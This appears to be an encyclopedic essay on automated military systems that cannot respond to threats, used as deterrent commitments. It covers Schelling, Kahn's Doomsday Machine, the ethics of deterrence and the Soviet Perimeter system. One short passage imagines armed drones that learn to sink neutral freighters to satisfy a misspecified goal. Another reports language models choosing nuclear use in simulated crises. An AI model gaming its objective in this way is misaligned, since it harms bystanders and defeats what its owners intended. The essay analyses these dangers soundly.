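# Deliberately unresponsive military AI as a deterrent commitment

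## Deterrent threats and the problem of believing them

A state can automate a threat by building a weapon, or a system that commands weapons, to strike when a stated condition is met. The system is designed so that nothing the enemy later says, offers or threatens will change what it does. The appeal is that an enemy might believe such a threat where it would doubt a president's word. Strategists have argued over the idea since about 1960. The Soviet Union came closest to carrying it out with Perimeter, a command system for nuclear retaliation that entered service in 1985. The spread of artificial intelligence (AI) into armed forces has revived the argument, because software can now make judgements that Cold War computers could not.

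A machine that nobody can pressure into stopping is dangerous because its owner may not be able to stop it either. How threats work, and why the largest are so hard to believe, helps explain why any government would consider building one.

### What a threat has to do

Coercion means using threats to shape what another party does. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, sets out the vocabulary that the economist Thomas Schelling gave the field in the 1960s, beginning with the contrast between coercion and brute force. An army can take a province by brute force, whereas a coercer has to wait for the other side to decide whether to comply.

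Deterrence is coercion that aims to stop an adversary from starting something, while compellence aims to make the adversary act or give up something it is already doing. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that one can deter by laying a minefield and waiting. Compellence takes more work because the threatening side has to set something in motion, fix a deadline, and be able to stop once the other side gives way. Biddle cites Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds about 35 percent of the time. Machines that wait for a condition, of which a minefield is a crude example, suit deterrence better.

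A threat also has to contain a promise. Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person believes that standing still will prevent the shot.

A threat's credibility is how likely the threatened party thinks the other side is to carry it out. The threatening state can influence this belief but can't control it. Schelling's example was that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the same army would defend France. A threat can work even if the target isn't certain it would be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) observe in *Delegating Destruction* that a target may give way merely because it finds the risk of punishment unacceptably high.

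An attacker that expects to gain *G* from an attack, and to lose *L* if the defender retaliates, has reason to hold back when *p* × *L* is greater than *G*, where *p* is its estimate of the probability of retaliation. If the loss is a thousand times the gain, a *p* of just over one in a thousand is enough. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, made much the same point in a passage that Wohlstetter (2010) collects in *Herman Kahn*, arguing that a small risk of utter destruction may deter a nation better than the certainty of lesser damage. This calculation assumes that the attacker reasons coolly. It also takes *p* as given, although the difficulty is in making the attacker believe that retaliation is likely enough.

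### Ruin on both sides

US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara gave the classic official account of nuclear deterrence in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967). He defined "first-strike capability" as the power to eliminate another country's retaliatory forces by attacking first. A second strike is the retaliation a country can still deliver after such an attack. McNamara said American policy depended on keeping a second-strike capability large enough to destroy the attacker as a viable society, which he called "assured destruction."

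The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers, 41 Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and he estimated that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. He insisted that a potential aggressor had to believe in both the weapons and the will to use them, though he could not count the will.

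When two states can each destroy the other in retaliation, the result is mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, coined the term in 1962 and intended the acronym to suggest that the strategy was mad. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara wrote that the Soviets seemed to view American forces as a potential first-strike threat, just as the Americans viewed Soviet forces.

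Decapitation is a first strike that kills the leaders, or cuts the communications, that a state needs to order retaliation. It could leave most of the weapons untouched. A missile submarine hidden at sea survives such an attack, but somebody still has to tell the crew to fire. To address this problem, Britain leaves letters of instruction for submarine commanders who lose contact with their government, and the Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter.

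Even if a country's weapons and chain of command survive an attack, its leaders might not retaliate. The threat of retaliation was meant to prevent the attack, and by then it has failed. Firing the remaining missiles would rebuild nothing and would invite another attack with whatever weapons the attacker had kept in reserve. Kahn thought many Americans had trouble seeing this. He wrote that if a president's anger abated long enough for him to consider the position, revenge might appear to make less sense than trying to make the best of things. An adversary can reason the same way before attacking, and may conclude that its enemy will not carry out the threat, even if the enemy sincerely means it now.

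Nuclear threats are harder to believe when less is at stake. A government that threatens nuclear war over an ally or a border province is threatening to start an exchange that it knows could destroy it. Schwartz and Horowitz call it irrational to actually use nuclear weapons against any state with a secure nuclear second strike. *When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, gives another reason for disbelief: the stigma on nuclear weapons makes using them politically and economically damaging even against states that cannot retaliate. Scholars disagree about whether nuclear threats achieve anything beyond self-defence. Schwartz and Horowitz cite statistics and case studies by Sechser and Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that they do.

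Schelling thought deterrent threats were weak because the side making them could have second thoughts. He feared the Soviets would expect the Americans to think it over and find a way to give them "one more chance". He proposed arranging matters in advance so that the threatening side could no longer back down, and using a machine is the most literal way to do that.

### Unresponsive to whom?

The owner is the state that deploys the AI system, and the adversary is the state the owner wants to deter. The system is unresponsive to the adversary if the adversary's threats, offers and messages do not change what the system does. It is unresponsive to the owner if the owner cannot stop or redirect it after switching it on. An override is any means of halting or recalling the system once it is on.

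Schelling gave a human example of how an unresponsive party looks to its adversary. When British and American diplomats warned Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s, about the damage he might do to his country, they could not tell whether he took in what they were saying, though his own government could presumably still talk to him. Schelling remarked that a threat cannot work on someone who cannot hear or understand it, and that the other side will probably not bother to make it.

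In a passage from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, which *Air Force Magazine* reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), Kahn imagined a deterrent that nobody could talk to. A computer watches hundreds of sensors across the United States and, if, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, sets off a device that destroys all human life. Coding errors aside, Kahn thought this close to ideal for deterring a direct attack. He rejected it because a failure would kill too many people and leave no chance of "human intervention, control, and final decision". He listed "inexorable" and "controllable" separately among six desirable qualities in a deterrent, and the Doomsday Machine is inexorable but not at all controllable.

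The central question is whether a state can make a system unresponsive to the adversary while keeping it responsive to the owner. The state could build a machine that ignores every message except a coded stop order from its own government, but the adversary could then threaten the government instead. If a president can halt the retaliation, the adversary can again hope to prevent it by frightening or bargaining with the president. An enemy might also steal the code. Without the stop order, though, the owner loses its means of changing the system's behaviour, which it will badly want if the machine turns out to be wrong.

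Giving up the override may even weaken deterrence. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that handing decisions to AI agents could make threats more credible while undermining the accompanying promise to spare an adversary that shows restraint. An adversary has less reason to trust that promise if it thinks nobody can reverse the decision to attack, or is merely unsure. This concern is strongest in the middle of a crisis. A machine that fires only when a state crosses a set line will not attack one that stays behind it, but a state that has crossed by mistake, or that fears the sensors will misread its movements, has nobody to explain itself to.

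Many weapons do not respond to their owners for reasons unrelated to deterrence. One example is a drone that flies on to its target using its own cameras and navigation after the enemy has jammed its radio link. Lonergan notes that drones can already manoeuvre, evade countermeasures and close in on targets autonomously. The operator cannot call the jammed drone back, but its designers wanted it to reach the target, not to change the enemy's beliefs, which puts it nearer to brute force than to coercion. A fair test is whether the owner would restore the link if doing so had no drawbacks. The drone's operator would, but an owner who wanted the missing link to make a threat believable would refuse and make sure the adversary knew it. One weapon can serve both purposes, as when a state advertises that jamming will not stop its drones.

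### From a fixed rule to a trained agent

Machines that could carry such a commitment differ in how much they have to interpret. Those that interpret least follow a fixed rule, such as launching if certain sensors fire. Kahn's five-bomb trigger is a rule of this kind, and Schwartz and Horowitz class Perimeter with the hard-coded systems, although it kept people in the chain. An engineer can work out in advance what a fixed rule will do with any set of sensor readings, but the rule may still be a bad one. Kahn's version counts explosions regardless of who caused them, so five American bombs going off by accident would satisfy it.

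Kahn also described a more elaborate device, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. Its owner would publish a detailed criminal code for the Soviet Union and give the computer enough information about world affairs to detect violations. The machine would have to interpret events to decide whether a foreign government had broken a law, rather than just count explosions. Machine-learning programs take this further, because they draw patterns from training data and perform tasks without explicit instructions. This makes their errors harder to foresee, and Schwartz and Horowitz point out that there is very little data on nuclear war to train them on.

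The system at the far end is a trained AI agent, a program that processes reports, infers what the other side is doing and plans a series of actions in response. Lonergan counts delegating decisions to such agents among the current or near-term military uses of AI, and warns that even a model's developers struggle to trace how it reached a given output. A fixed rule ignores diplomatic messages because it has no input for them, but a trained agent can interpret pleas and bluffs, so an owner who wants it to be unresponsive would have to train it to disregard them.

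How much a machine interprets is separate from how many people must act before a launch. Once someone activates it, an automatic system needs no further human decision, while a semi-automatic one still needs a person to act. Governments often describe the human part as keeping a "human in the loop", but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says this phrase has no agreed definition.

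A system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or applies a rule, that differ from what its owner intended. For example, a navy might train a fleet of armed drones to keep enemy warships out of a strait, and score them in simulation by how empty the strait stays. The drones could learn that sinking neutral freighters empties it fastest. Their sensors and missiles would work correctly, but the navy would have rewarded an empty strait when it only wanted enemy warships kept out.

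### What kind of evidence there is

There are few historical cases to study. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which may still be active in some form, but Kahn's machines remained hypothetical. Schwartz and Horowitz found so little historical data on automated systems in nuclear coercion that they turned to experiments.

Most of the argument is therefore theoretical, from Schelling's prose reasoning to recent formal models. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) analyses the value of committing in advance to turn a state's resolve, its willingness to fight, into visible and costly actions. It suggests making this commitment through laws or automated algorithms. These algorithms can be far milder than a doomsday device. One might issue warnings that set off expensive precautions, or use up ammunition without hurting anyone. A model like this can show what follows if the adversary believes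 in the commitment, but other methods are needed to assess whether a real adversary would believe in it.

In recent experiments, Schwartz and Horowitz described an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 to 800 British citizens, then to about 1,060 more, and finally to 117 members of the UK Parliament. They compared responses to a nuclear threat that Vladimir Putin would carry out himself with responses to one that a computer would carry out. The results show what people say about a hypothetical crisis, which is limited evidence of what a cabinet would do in a real one.

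*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a tournament of simulated nuclear crises in which leading language models made the decisions. In the game between two copies of Anthropic's Claude, the pairing in which each side had most reason to believe the other, nuclear weapons were used on turn 4 and the game ended in a knockout on turn 7. Both sides took the threats seriously and escalated anyway. One short game between two copies of the same model is weak evidence about governments, but it is a counterexample to the assumption that a believed threat will always deter.

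## How giving up choice makes a threat believable

Well before he wrote *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling had worked out how someone might make themselves unable to back down. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short memoir from 1993, he recalled that he got the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice. He set it out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The essay's central claim is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

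### The house and the bet

Schelling begins with a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He would like to pay $16,000, and the seller knows both figures. If he announces that he won't go above $16,000, the seller won't believe him, because he would rather pay $18,000 than lose the house. But if he first makes an enforceable bet with a third person that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, then paying $17,000 would cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He can now truthfully say that he won't go higher, and a seller who has seen the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

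Schelling noted a weakness in the buyer's bet with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third person collects nothing. The seller then bargains with the third person instead of the buyer. An automated weapon with a stop code has the same weakness, because an adversary can bargain with whoever holds the code. Schelling's remedy was to bet with so many people that buying them all off would cost too much. A machine with no stop code doesn't need this remedy, because nobody holds a code to bargain over.

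Some threats require no binding. A shop that says it will cut its prices if its rival does may only be describing what it would want to do anyway. Schelling was interested in threats of mutual harm, which the threatener does not want to carry out before or after the other side acts. The threatener still has a reason to bind itself in advance, because if the threat works, it never has to act. Schelling wrote that "the more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment."

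The other side also has to know about the commitment. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviets have built a doomsday machine but have not yet announced it, so it cannot deter anyone, however reliably it works. A single bomb from one American B-52, sent by a rogue commander without the president's authority, is enough to trigger it. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked with Herman Kahn at RAND, recalls in a book excerpt published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW that Kubrick took the machine's name and concept from Kahn.

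Vague terms weaken a commitment too. If a state promises to punish "aggression", both sides will later have reason to agree that what happened fell short of it. Schelling therefore advised tying threats to visible acts and leaving as little as possible to judgement, even if the line had to be somewhat arbitrary. For example, one might penalise carrying a weapon because that is easier to observe than an intention to use it. This approach suits a machine, whose sensors can detect explosions or border crossings but not motives. It also means punishing some people who carried the weapon without intending to use it.

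When a person's threat fails, there is usually still time to back out before carrying it out. Schelling described this stage, in which both sides would like to undo the commitment and may look for an excuse to do so. He thought they might well fail to find one, since each side would want a different way out. A machine that fires as soon as its condition is met removes this stage, which makes the threat more believable but the outcome worse if the threat fails.

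### Fixed instructions, silence and madness

A party can bind itself by sending an agent who has no authority to concede. In another version of the house sale, a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Even if the seller is more persuasive than the agent, the agent can't offer more. Schelling saw the same device in diplomacy, where an American negotiator whose position Congress has fixed by law can be harder to move than one who is free to concede. A computer running a fixed rule is an agent of this kind, with the advantage that it can't exceed its instructions out of pity or fear.

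Schelling also described agents who have their own reasons to be stubborn. A motorist who threatens to sue over a small accident may not mean it, but the motorist's insurance company has a reputation to protect in later cases. An AI agent that has learned to pursue a goal is more like the insurer than the man with the sealed instructions. Its owner gets a stubborn agent without spelling out every act in advance, but has to hope that the agent's reasons are the right ones.

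Cutting off communication works differently, by preventing the other side's threats from arriving. A kidnapper can't collect a ransom from relatives he can't reach. Some trucks in the 1950s carried signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and lock. A time lock protects a bank in much the same way, because threatening the manager will not open the vault. In a nuclear war, an attacker that has held weapons back after its first strike can threaten to destroy the victim's remaining cities if the victim retaliates. The victim's government might give in, but a retaliatory system that can't receive the threat would retaliate anyway.

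A military AI has to be unresponsive, and the adversary has to know that it is, before the adversary decides what to do. Schelling warned that "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town" once a messenger arrives with a threat that the other side has already committed to carrying out.

Madness is the oldest of these methods. Schelling observed that threats often fail to control madmen and small children. A man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Schelling had also heard that patients in mental hospitals seemed to cultivate a carelessness about injury that made them harder to discipline. He concluded that it can be rational to want to be less than fully rational.

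Kahn later called tactics of this sort the "rationality of irrationality". In a passage that Wohlstetter reprints, he imagined a reckless leader with thermonuclear weapons who tells his opponent that one of them has to be reasonable, and that it won't be him. Kahn thought this gave the reckless leader a bargaining advantage, and that a totalitarian state might use it. He did not think the United States could, because it is a democracy and its democratic allies would have to tolerate the act.

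For his purposes, Schelling treated rationality as a collection of abilities rather than something deep in the soul. It includes a person's hearing aid, the reliability of the mail and the good sense of his subordinates, and Schelling noted that one can deliberately damage any of these. A state that automates its retaliation seems to gain the advantage of irrationality while its leaders stay calm and sensible in public, because the inability to respond to threats lies in their equipment. Even Schelling admitted that the idea of giving up all control over one's future actions and making one's responses automatic was "a hard one to swallow".

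### Chicken and the need for a condition

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each would rather swerve than crash, but would most like to keep going while the other swerves. Schelling noted that if one driver speeds up until he cannot stop, and the other realises it, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

He borrowed the phrase "last clear chance" from accident law, where it means the last point at which somebody could have prevented a collision. A commitment leaves the other side with the last clear chance. In a footnote he suggested, half seriously, that the first driver to become fully and visibly insured should get the right of way, since that driver no longer has a reason to avoid the crash. The other driver can't do the same because no company will now insure him. If each driver gives up the ability to stop before learning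 that the other has done so, they crash.

Schelling used small games in which each side has two moves to show that the side making a deterrent threat has to commit itself to a conditional choice, one that depends on what the other side does. A state committed to launching its missiles whatever happened would give its adversary no reason to hold back. People often explain automated retaliation by comparing it to the game of chicken, but the driver who cannot stop has made an unconditional commitment.

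Unlike the driver with no brakes, the retaliating machine therefore needs a way to detect whether an attack has happened. How well its threat deters depends on how accurate that detection is. If the machine might strike without an attack, its adversary has less reason to hold back.

### The arithmetic of a device

A small example with illustrative numbers shows how much certainty a deterrent threat needs. An attacker considers seizing something from an owner. If the owner yields, the attacker gains *g* = 10 and the owner loses 10. If the owner retaliates, the attacker loses *c* = 100 and the owner also loses 100.

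Once attacked, the owner can lose 10 by yielding or 100 by retaliating, so it yields. The attacker can work this out beforehand, so it expects to gain 10 and attacks. The owner's threat fails even though retaliation would hurt the attacker ten times as much as the attack would help it.

Now suppose the owner installs a device that retaliates with probability *q* if an attack comes, and that the owner cannot interfere. If the device doesn't fire, the owner yields as before. The attacker's expected result from attacking is 10 × (1 − *q*) − 100 × *q*, or 10 − 110*q*. This falls below zero once *q* exceeds 10/110, which is 1/11, or about 9 percent. In general the device deters when

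*q* > *g* / (*g* + *c*).

The rougher comparison of *p* × *L* with *G* would give 10 percent for the same stakes. The figure here is a little lower because an attacker that suffers retaliation does not keep its gain. Schelling reached the same condition with the attacker's gain set at 1 and its loss at *X*. The probability of punishment then has to exceed 1/(1 + *X*).

Deterrence depends on the attacker's estimate of *q*. If the attacker thinks a device is a bluff, that estimate is zero, even if the device works perfectly. Experiments have to test whether people actually think an automated threat is more likely to be carried out than a human one.

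Schelling hesitated to set *q* at 100 percent because threats sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to their size. The owner may have misjudged what the attacker wants, the attacker may not have received the message, or it may already be committed to attacking. Let *f* be the chance that the attack comes anyway. With a device strong enough to deter, the owner's expected loss is *f* × (10 + 90*q*), compared with a certain loss of 10 without one. Leaving aside the device's price and any chance that it fires unprovoked, the device is worth having only if *f* is less than 10/(10 + 90*q*).

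| Chance of retaliation (*q*) | Attacker's expected result | Owner's expected loss if the attack comes anyway | Device is worth having if *f* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +4.5 (attacks) | 14.5 | never |
| 10% | −1 (holds back) | 19 | 53% |
| 25% | −17.5 (holds back) | 32.5 | 31% |
| 100% | −100 (holds back) | 100 | 10% |

A device that is certain to retaliate makes sense only if the owner is at least 90 percent sure that deterrence will work. One that retaliates a tenth of the time makes sense even if deterrence has only about an even chance of working. For this simple case, Schelling advised choosing the smallest probability of retaliation that still deters.

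He limited the advice to cases where *f* stays the same whatever *q* is, as it would if the only danger were a broken telephone line. If attackers differ in how much they want the prize, a higher *q* will stop more of them. An owner unsure of the attacker's *g* and *c* would be wise to leave a margin above 9 percent, though not necessarily a large one.

### Leaving something to chance

A president who keeps the decision to retaliate can't easily threaten a 10 percent chance of retaliation. After any attack, the president would still prefer yielding to retaliating, so the actual probability would be close to zero. Schelling made this point about threats containing the word "may". A president who says "we may retaliate" admits to having kept the decision, and the other side will guess how the president is likely to decide.

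Schelling's solution, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance", was to let the uncertainty come from something the threatener doesn't control. The threat becomes "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure". The uncertainty might come from an accident, a third party, a false alarm or "imperfection in the machinery of decision". The Soviet Union might doubt that any American president would choose nuclear war over Berlin and still worry that a fight over Berlin would turn into a nuclear war.

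Schelling used this to reinterpret brinkmanship. He described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery further down, rather than the cliff edge people usually picture, where one can stand firmly and decide whether to jump. Someone who walks onto the slope may fall despite trying not to, and drag down whoever is roped to him. A threat to jump is hard to believe, but an opponent can see that they are both already on the slope.

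The purest version is a machine Schelling imagined, a small black box containing a roulette wheel and a device that is sure to provoke total war if the wrong combination comes up. He would set it running, tell the Russians the daily odds, and show them that it would go on spinning until they met his demands and that he could do nothing to stop it. The Russians don't have to believe that Schelling would choose war, because he no longer has a choice to make. In a footnote he added that the more automatic the box is, the less the enemy gains by prolonging the crisis to test his nerve.

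The box ignores messages from both sides, and only compliance turns it off. As a tool of compellence, it is more dangerous than a device that waits for an attack, because the risk starts when the owner switches it on and continues while the other side decides. If the risk is 1 percent a week, the chance that everyone is ruined within ten weeks is about 9.6 percent. The weekly risk has to be small for this use, because a box that was sure to go off on the first day would destroy its owner before anyone could comply.

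Schelling used the box as an ideal case to explain murkier actions, such as sending an armoured column to Berlin if the Soviets cut off access by land. He didn't propose building one. In Schelling's opinion, the landing of American troops in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded precisely because it was risky, but it is hard to see how anyone could separate the effect of the shared risk from the effect of the troops.

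If a one-in-eleven chance of retaliation is enough to deter, an automated weapon doesn't have to be very reliable, and even its flaws may frighten an adversary. But those flaws could also make it strike when there has been no attack, just as a dog that threatens to bite trespassers may, as Schelling noted, bite some people who are not trespassing.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon developed Schelling's insight into a distinction between two ways a leader can convince another state that a threat is serious. Most later work on signals between states has adopted this distinction. A leader who ties hands creates a penalty that applies only if the other side issues a challenge and the leader then backs down. The usual example is a public promise that voters will punish the leader for breaking. A leader who sinks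 costs spends something at the start that can't be recovered whatever happens. In Fearon's definition, sunk costs "do not affect the relative value of fighting versus acquiescing" (quoted in Quek 2020, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*).

In the worked example, retaliating after an attack leaves the owner 90 worse off than yielding. Spending 50 on new missiles beforehand doesn't change that gap, because the money is gone whichever the owner chooses. The spending can persuade the attacker only indirectly, as evidence that the owner values the prize more than the attacker had assumed. A public promise does change the gap by adding a penalty for yielding, but the penalty would have to exceed 90 to make retaliation the better choice, and few voters could inflict a punishment comparable with a nuclear war. A device that the owner cannot stop is the extreme case of tied hands, because once it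 has fired, the owner can no longer yield, even by accepting a penalty.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though the ability to tie hands creates a greater risk of war. They also never bluff, meaning that they never incur or create these costs and then fail to respond to a challenge. Fearon found the absence of bluffing puzzling, because the reasoning behind it clearly doesn't operate in every real crisis. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argued that mobilising an army both sinks costs and ties hands, because it costs money whatever the outcome and raises the chance of winning if war comes. When Slantchev put the two effects into one model, bluffing became possible.

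An automated deterrent would also combine more than one type of signal. Quek sorts signals by when the cost falls and whether it depends on what the sender does later, which adds two types, including "installment costs", which a state keeps incurring after it has sent the signal. Building the device sinks money, and maintaining it adds instalments. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, where the instalments include the risk of nuclear accidents, misuse and loss of control. On this view, a government shows resolve by tolerating a dangerous system, which gives it a troubling reason to leave the danger in place.

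Quek also found in experiments that sunk costs, tied hands and instalments all made a threat more credible when the costs were high but had no effect when they were low. The exception was a fourth type, which Quek calls reducible costs, where the sender pays at the start and can recover the money by carrying out the threat. If the pattern holds for governments, a partial commitment that a state could escape with a modest penalty may do very little to make its threat credible.

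### Intending what one would not do

Philosophers have studied the same problem as a question about intention. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka considered a defender who can prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to harm innocent people if it happens. His later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, describes a nation, N, in this position. N knows that retaliating would punish the leaders who attacked it and stop them from dominating the postwar world, but would also kill many millions of civilians, set back the whole world's recovery, and perhaps put enough fallout and ash into the air to end the human race. N has good reason to intend to retaliate, because the intention may prevent the attack, but no good reason to actually retaliate if the attack happens.

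Kavka thought this was a real paradox. A person can't decide to intend something while knowing that, when the time comes, there will be every reason not to do it. A rational and morally good person in N's position therefore couldn't form the intention. To protect the country, such a person would first have to become worse, for example more vengeful, and most people think it is wrong to corrupt oneself deliberately.

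David Gauthier took the other side in a 1984 article in *Ethics*, judging the intention and the act together as a single policy. Suppose that in the worked example a sincere intention to always retaliate would fail to deter only 5 percent of the time. The policy would have an expected loss of 5, compared with a certain loss of 10 without it, so adopting it is rational. Gauthier held that it is then also rational to carry out the policy when deterrence fails, because a person who would reconsider at that point never had the intention that made the policy work.

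Kavka's and Gauthier's defenders disagree about what is relevant after deterrence has failed. Kavka's defender considers only the two remaining options, losing 100 or losing 10, and sees no reason to choose the first. Gauthier's defender also counts the 95 percent of cases in which nothing happens, which are available only to someone who would choose to lose 100. Kavka's view seems to better describe what a government would actually do once deterrence had failed, because the policy could no longer bring any benefit and the government could still spare the people who would otherwise die.

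A machine lets its owner avoid the dispute. Nobody has to keep intending to retaliate once an attack begins, or develop the vengeful disposition that Kavka's defender needed. The owner makes only one decision, to build and activate the device, while deterrence may still succeed. With the same numbers, that decision has an expected loss of 5, compared with 10 for the alternative, so it is rational on both Kavka's view and Gauthier's.

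Whether the owner was right to build the machine is a separate question. The most familiar moral objection to nuclear deterrence, as McMahan describes it in *Deterrence and Deontology*, is that it involves a conditional intention to use the weapons immorally. Handing retaliation to a machine might seem to answer this, but arguably the builder still intends the machine to do what the builder would not. McMahan rejects the argument from intention, but believes there are strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence that don't depend on it. David Lewis made the related point in *Devil's Bargains* that a deterrent intention may be wrong simply because it is too risky or unlikely to succeed. Both objections apply fully to a machine.

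Automation may even remove an excuse for making threats. The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein, in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, gives the example of a military commander who may threaten an enemy with disproportionate retaliation even though carrying it out would ordinarily be wrong. This helps a human commander, who can make the threat and then not go through with it. An owner who switches on an unstoppable device gives up that option and accepts, in the example, a 5 percent chance of killing people whom it would be wrong to kill.

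### Kahn's tests for a deterrent

Kahn had already asked what a deterrent should do besides deter, and he set six tests. As Wohlstetter lists them, a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident prone and controllable. The first three concern how the adversary sees the threat, and the last two the danger to everyone else, including the owner.

Kahn's Doomsday Machine does very well on the first part of the list, and at the roughly $10 billion he imagined, it might even have counted as cheap. He still found it "totally unsatisfactory" because one had to consider what would happen if deterrence failed.

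The worked example illustrates this objection. A loss of 100 is already enough to deter the attacker. Suppose the owner replaces the device with one that is certain to destroy both sides completely, and put the owner's loss at 100,000. In practice, the new device deters the attacker no better than the old one. But it is worth having only if the chance of failure is below one in 10,000, rather than one in ten, and no government could know that its deterrent was that reliable.

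Kahn expected officials to see this without doing the arithmetic. He wrote that most decision-makers would rather back down to the point of surrender, or run a large risk of surprise attack, than buy a Doomsday Machine. He had once worried that some colonel would hear about the idea and write a formal requirement for one, and he was surprised by how unanimously people rejected it. He also reported asking people to choose between a system that no enemy could destroy but that carried a 1 percent risk of accidental war, and one that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Most chose the second. He doesn't say whom he asked, so their answers are better treated as a sign of what worried his audiences than as a survey.

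Kahn was more concerned about the Homicide Pact Machine, a milder device than the Doomsday Machine. If deterrence failed, it would automatically cause both countries to be destroyed, each by the other's weapons. It has many of the same faults as the Doomsday Machine. Kahn observed drily that practical men preferred it because they would at least be killed by the enemy's equipment rather than their own. He thought the idea was dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

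Removing the computer did not satisfy Kahn either. He wrote that a Doomsday Machine under the reliable control of a few leaders was "still not controllable enough", since no country would want to spend billions to give a handful of people that power over the world. His idea of control also included limits on how much harm the machine could do and who could order it.

His objection is an early form of the paradox about unresponsive AI weapons. If an attack comes even though the owner has a device that is certain to retaliate, the owner will lose 100, but with a working override it could stop the device and lose only 10. That difference of 90 is why the attacker didn't believe the owner's threat before it had the device, and an attacker that knows about the override will expect the owner to use it. The owner might want the override only for accidents and malfunctions, but unless something restricts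 it to those cases, it will also work after a real attack.

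## How the Soviet Perimeter system worked and where people stayed in it

Soviet engineers faced Kahn's difficulty in practice. In the 1970s they began work on Perimeter, which people in the West usually call the Dead Hand. One early design would have launched automatically unless somebody sent an order to stop. The Soviet Union dropped that feature, and the version that entered combat service in January 1985 kept people at two points in the launch sequence.

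In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Pavel Podvig (2026) uses "Dead Hand" for the general Soviet approach to commanding nuclear forces after a devastating attack, and "Perimeter" for one of several communication systems that served it. Witnesses who disagree about whether the Dead Hand was automatic may be talking about different parts of it.

### Fear of decapitation

In the Soviet Union, only a few top leaders could decide to use nuclear weapons. An attack on them and the central command post could therefore have prevented any retaliation, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of Podvig's book on Russian nuclear forces.

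Much of what outsiders know about Soviet thinking on this comes from *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews that the Pentagon contractor BDM held with former officers and weapons designers as the Soviet Union was collapsing and soon afterwards. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s he firmly believed the United States was willing and able to strike first. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party's Central Committee, said his department treated the early 1980s as a pre-war period and organised night shifts so that someone was always on duty. Because the US Pershing II missiles in Europe couldn't reach most Soviet missiles, he thought they could only be meant for the leaders in Moscow.

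By Korobushin's account, satellites could detect an American missile attack about 30 minutes before impact, but officers did not consider it confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first explosion. An order then took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to the launch sites. That left leaders a little over ten minutes to decide, if they were fit to do so. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) retells a general's memory of a 1972 exercise in which officers briefed the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev on an American attack that would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When they asked him to push a button, Brezhnev trembled and asked his defence minister whether this was "definitely an exercise".

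The alternative was to absorb the attack and retaliate afterwards. Podvig writes that this had been the main Soviet plan since the early 1970s, although Korobushin insisted that he and his colleagues had prepared only to launch before the enemy's warheads landed. Waiting was also risky. Viktor Surikov, who spent three decades building and testing missiles, told Hines that the people who really knew Soviet equipment did not trust it, including the communications, to survive an attack and respond effectively.

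Andrian Danilevich, a general who advised successive chiefs of the General Staff, the Soviet military's highest body, described the engineering history to Hines as two opposite problems. The Soviet Union first built safeguards to ensure that nobody could launch a weapon without permission. It then worked on guaranteeing that the weapons would be launched. An attack on the leadership can leave the safeguards locked, so each one makes a launch harder to guarantee.

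### From the preliminary command to the launch

The sequence normally starts with a warning from satellites and radars, which goes to the General Staff and to terminals the top leaders have at hand. The supreme commander can then issue a preliminary command, which connects the links of the command system so that they can carry a launch order but does not launch anything itself. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, probably nobody could send a launch order without it. In a severe crisis, the supreme commander can issue the preliminary command before any warning arrives.

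Probably at the same moment, the supreme commander also authorises the command posts to retaliate on their own if they lose contact with the leadership. They may do so only after seismic and other sensors register nuclear explosions on national territory and the equipment confirms that contact with the supreme commander has been lost.

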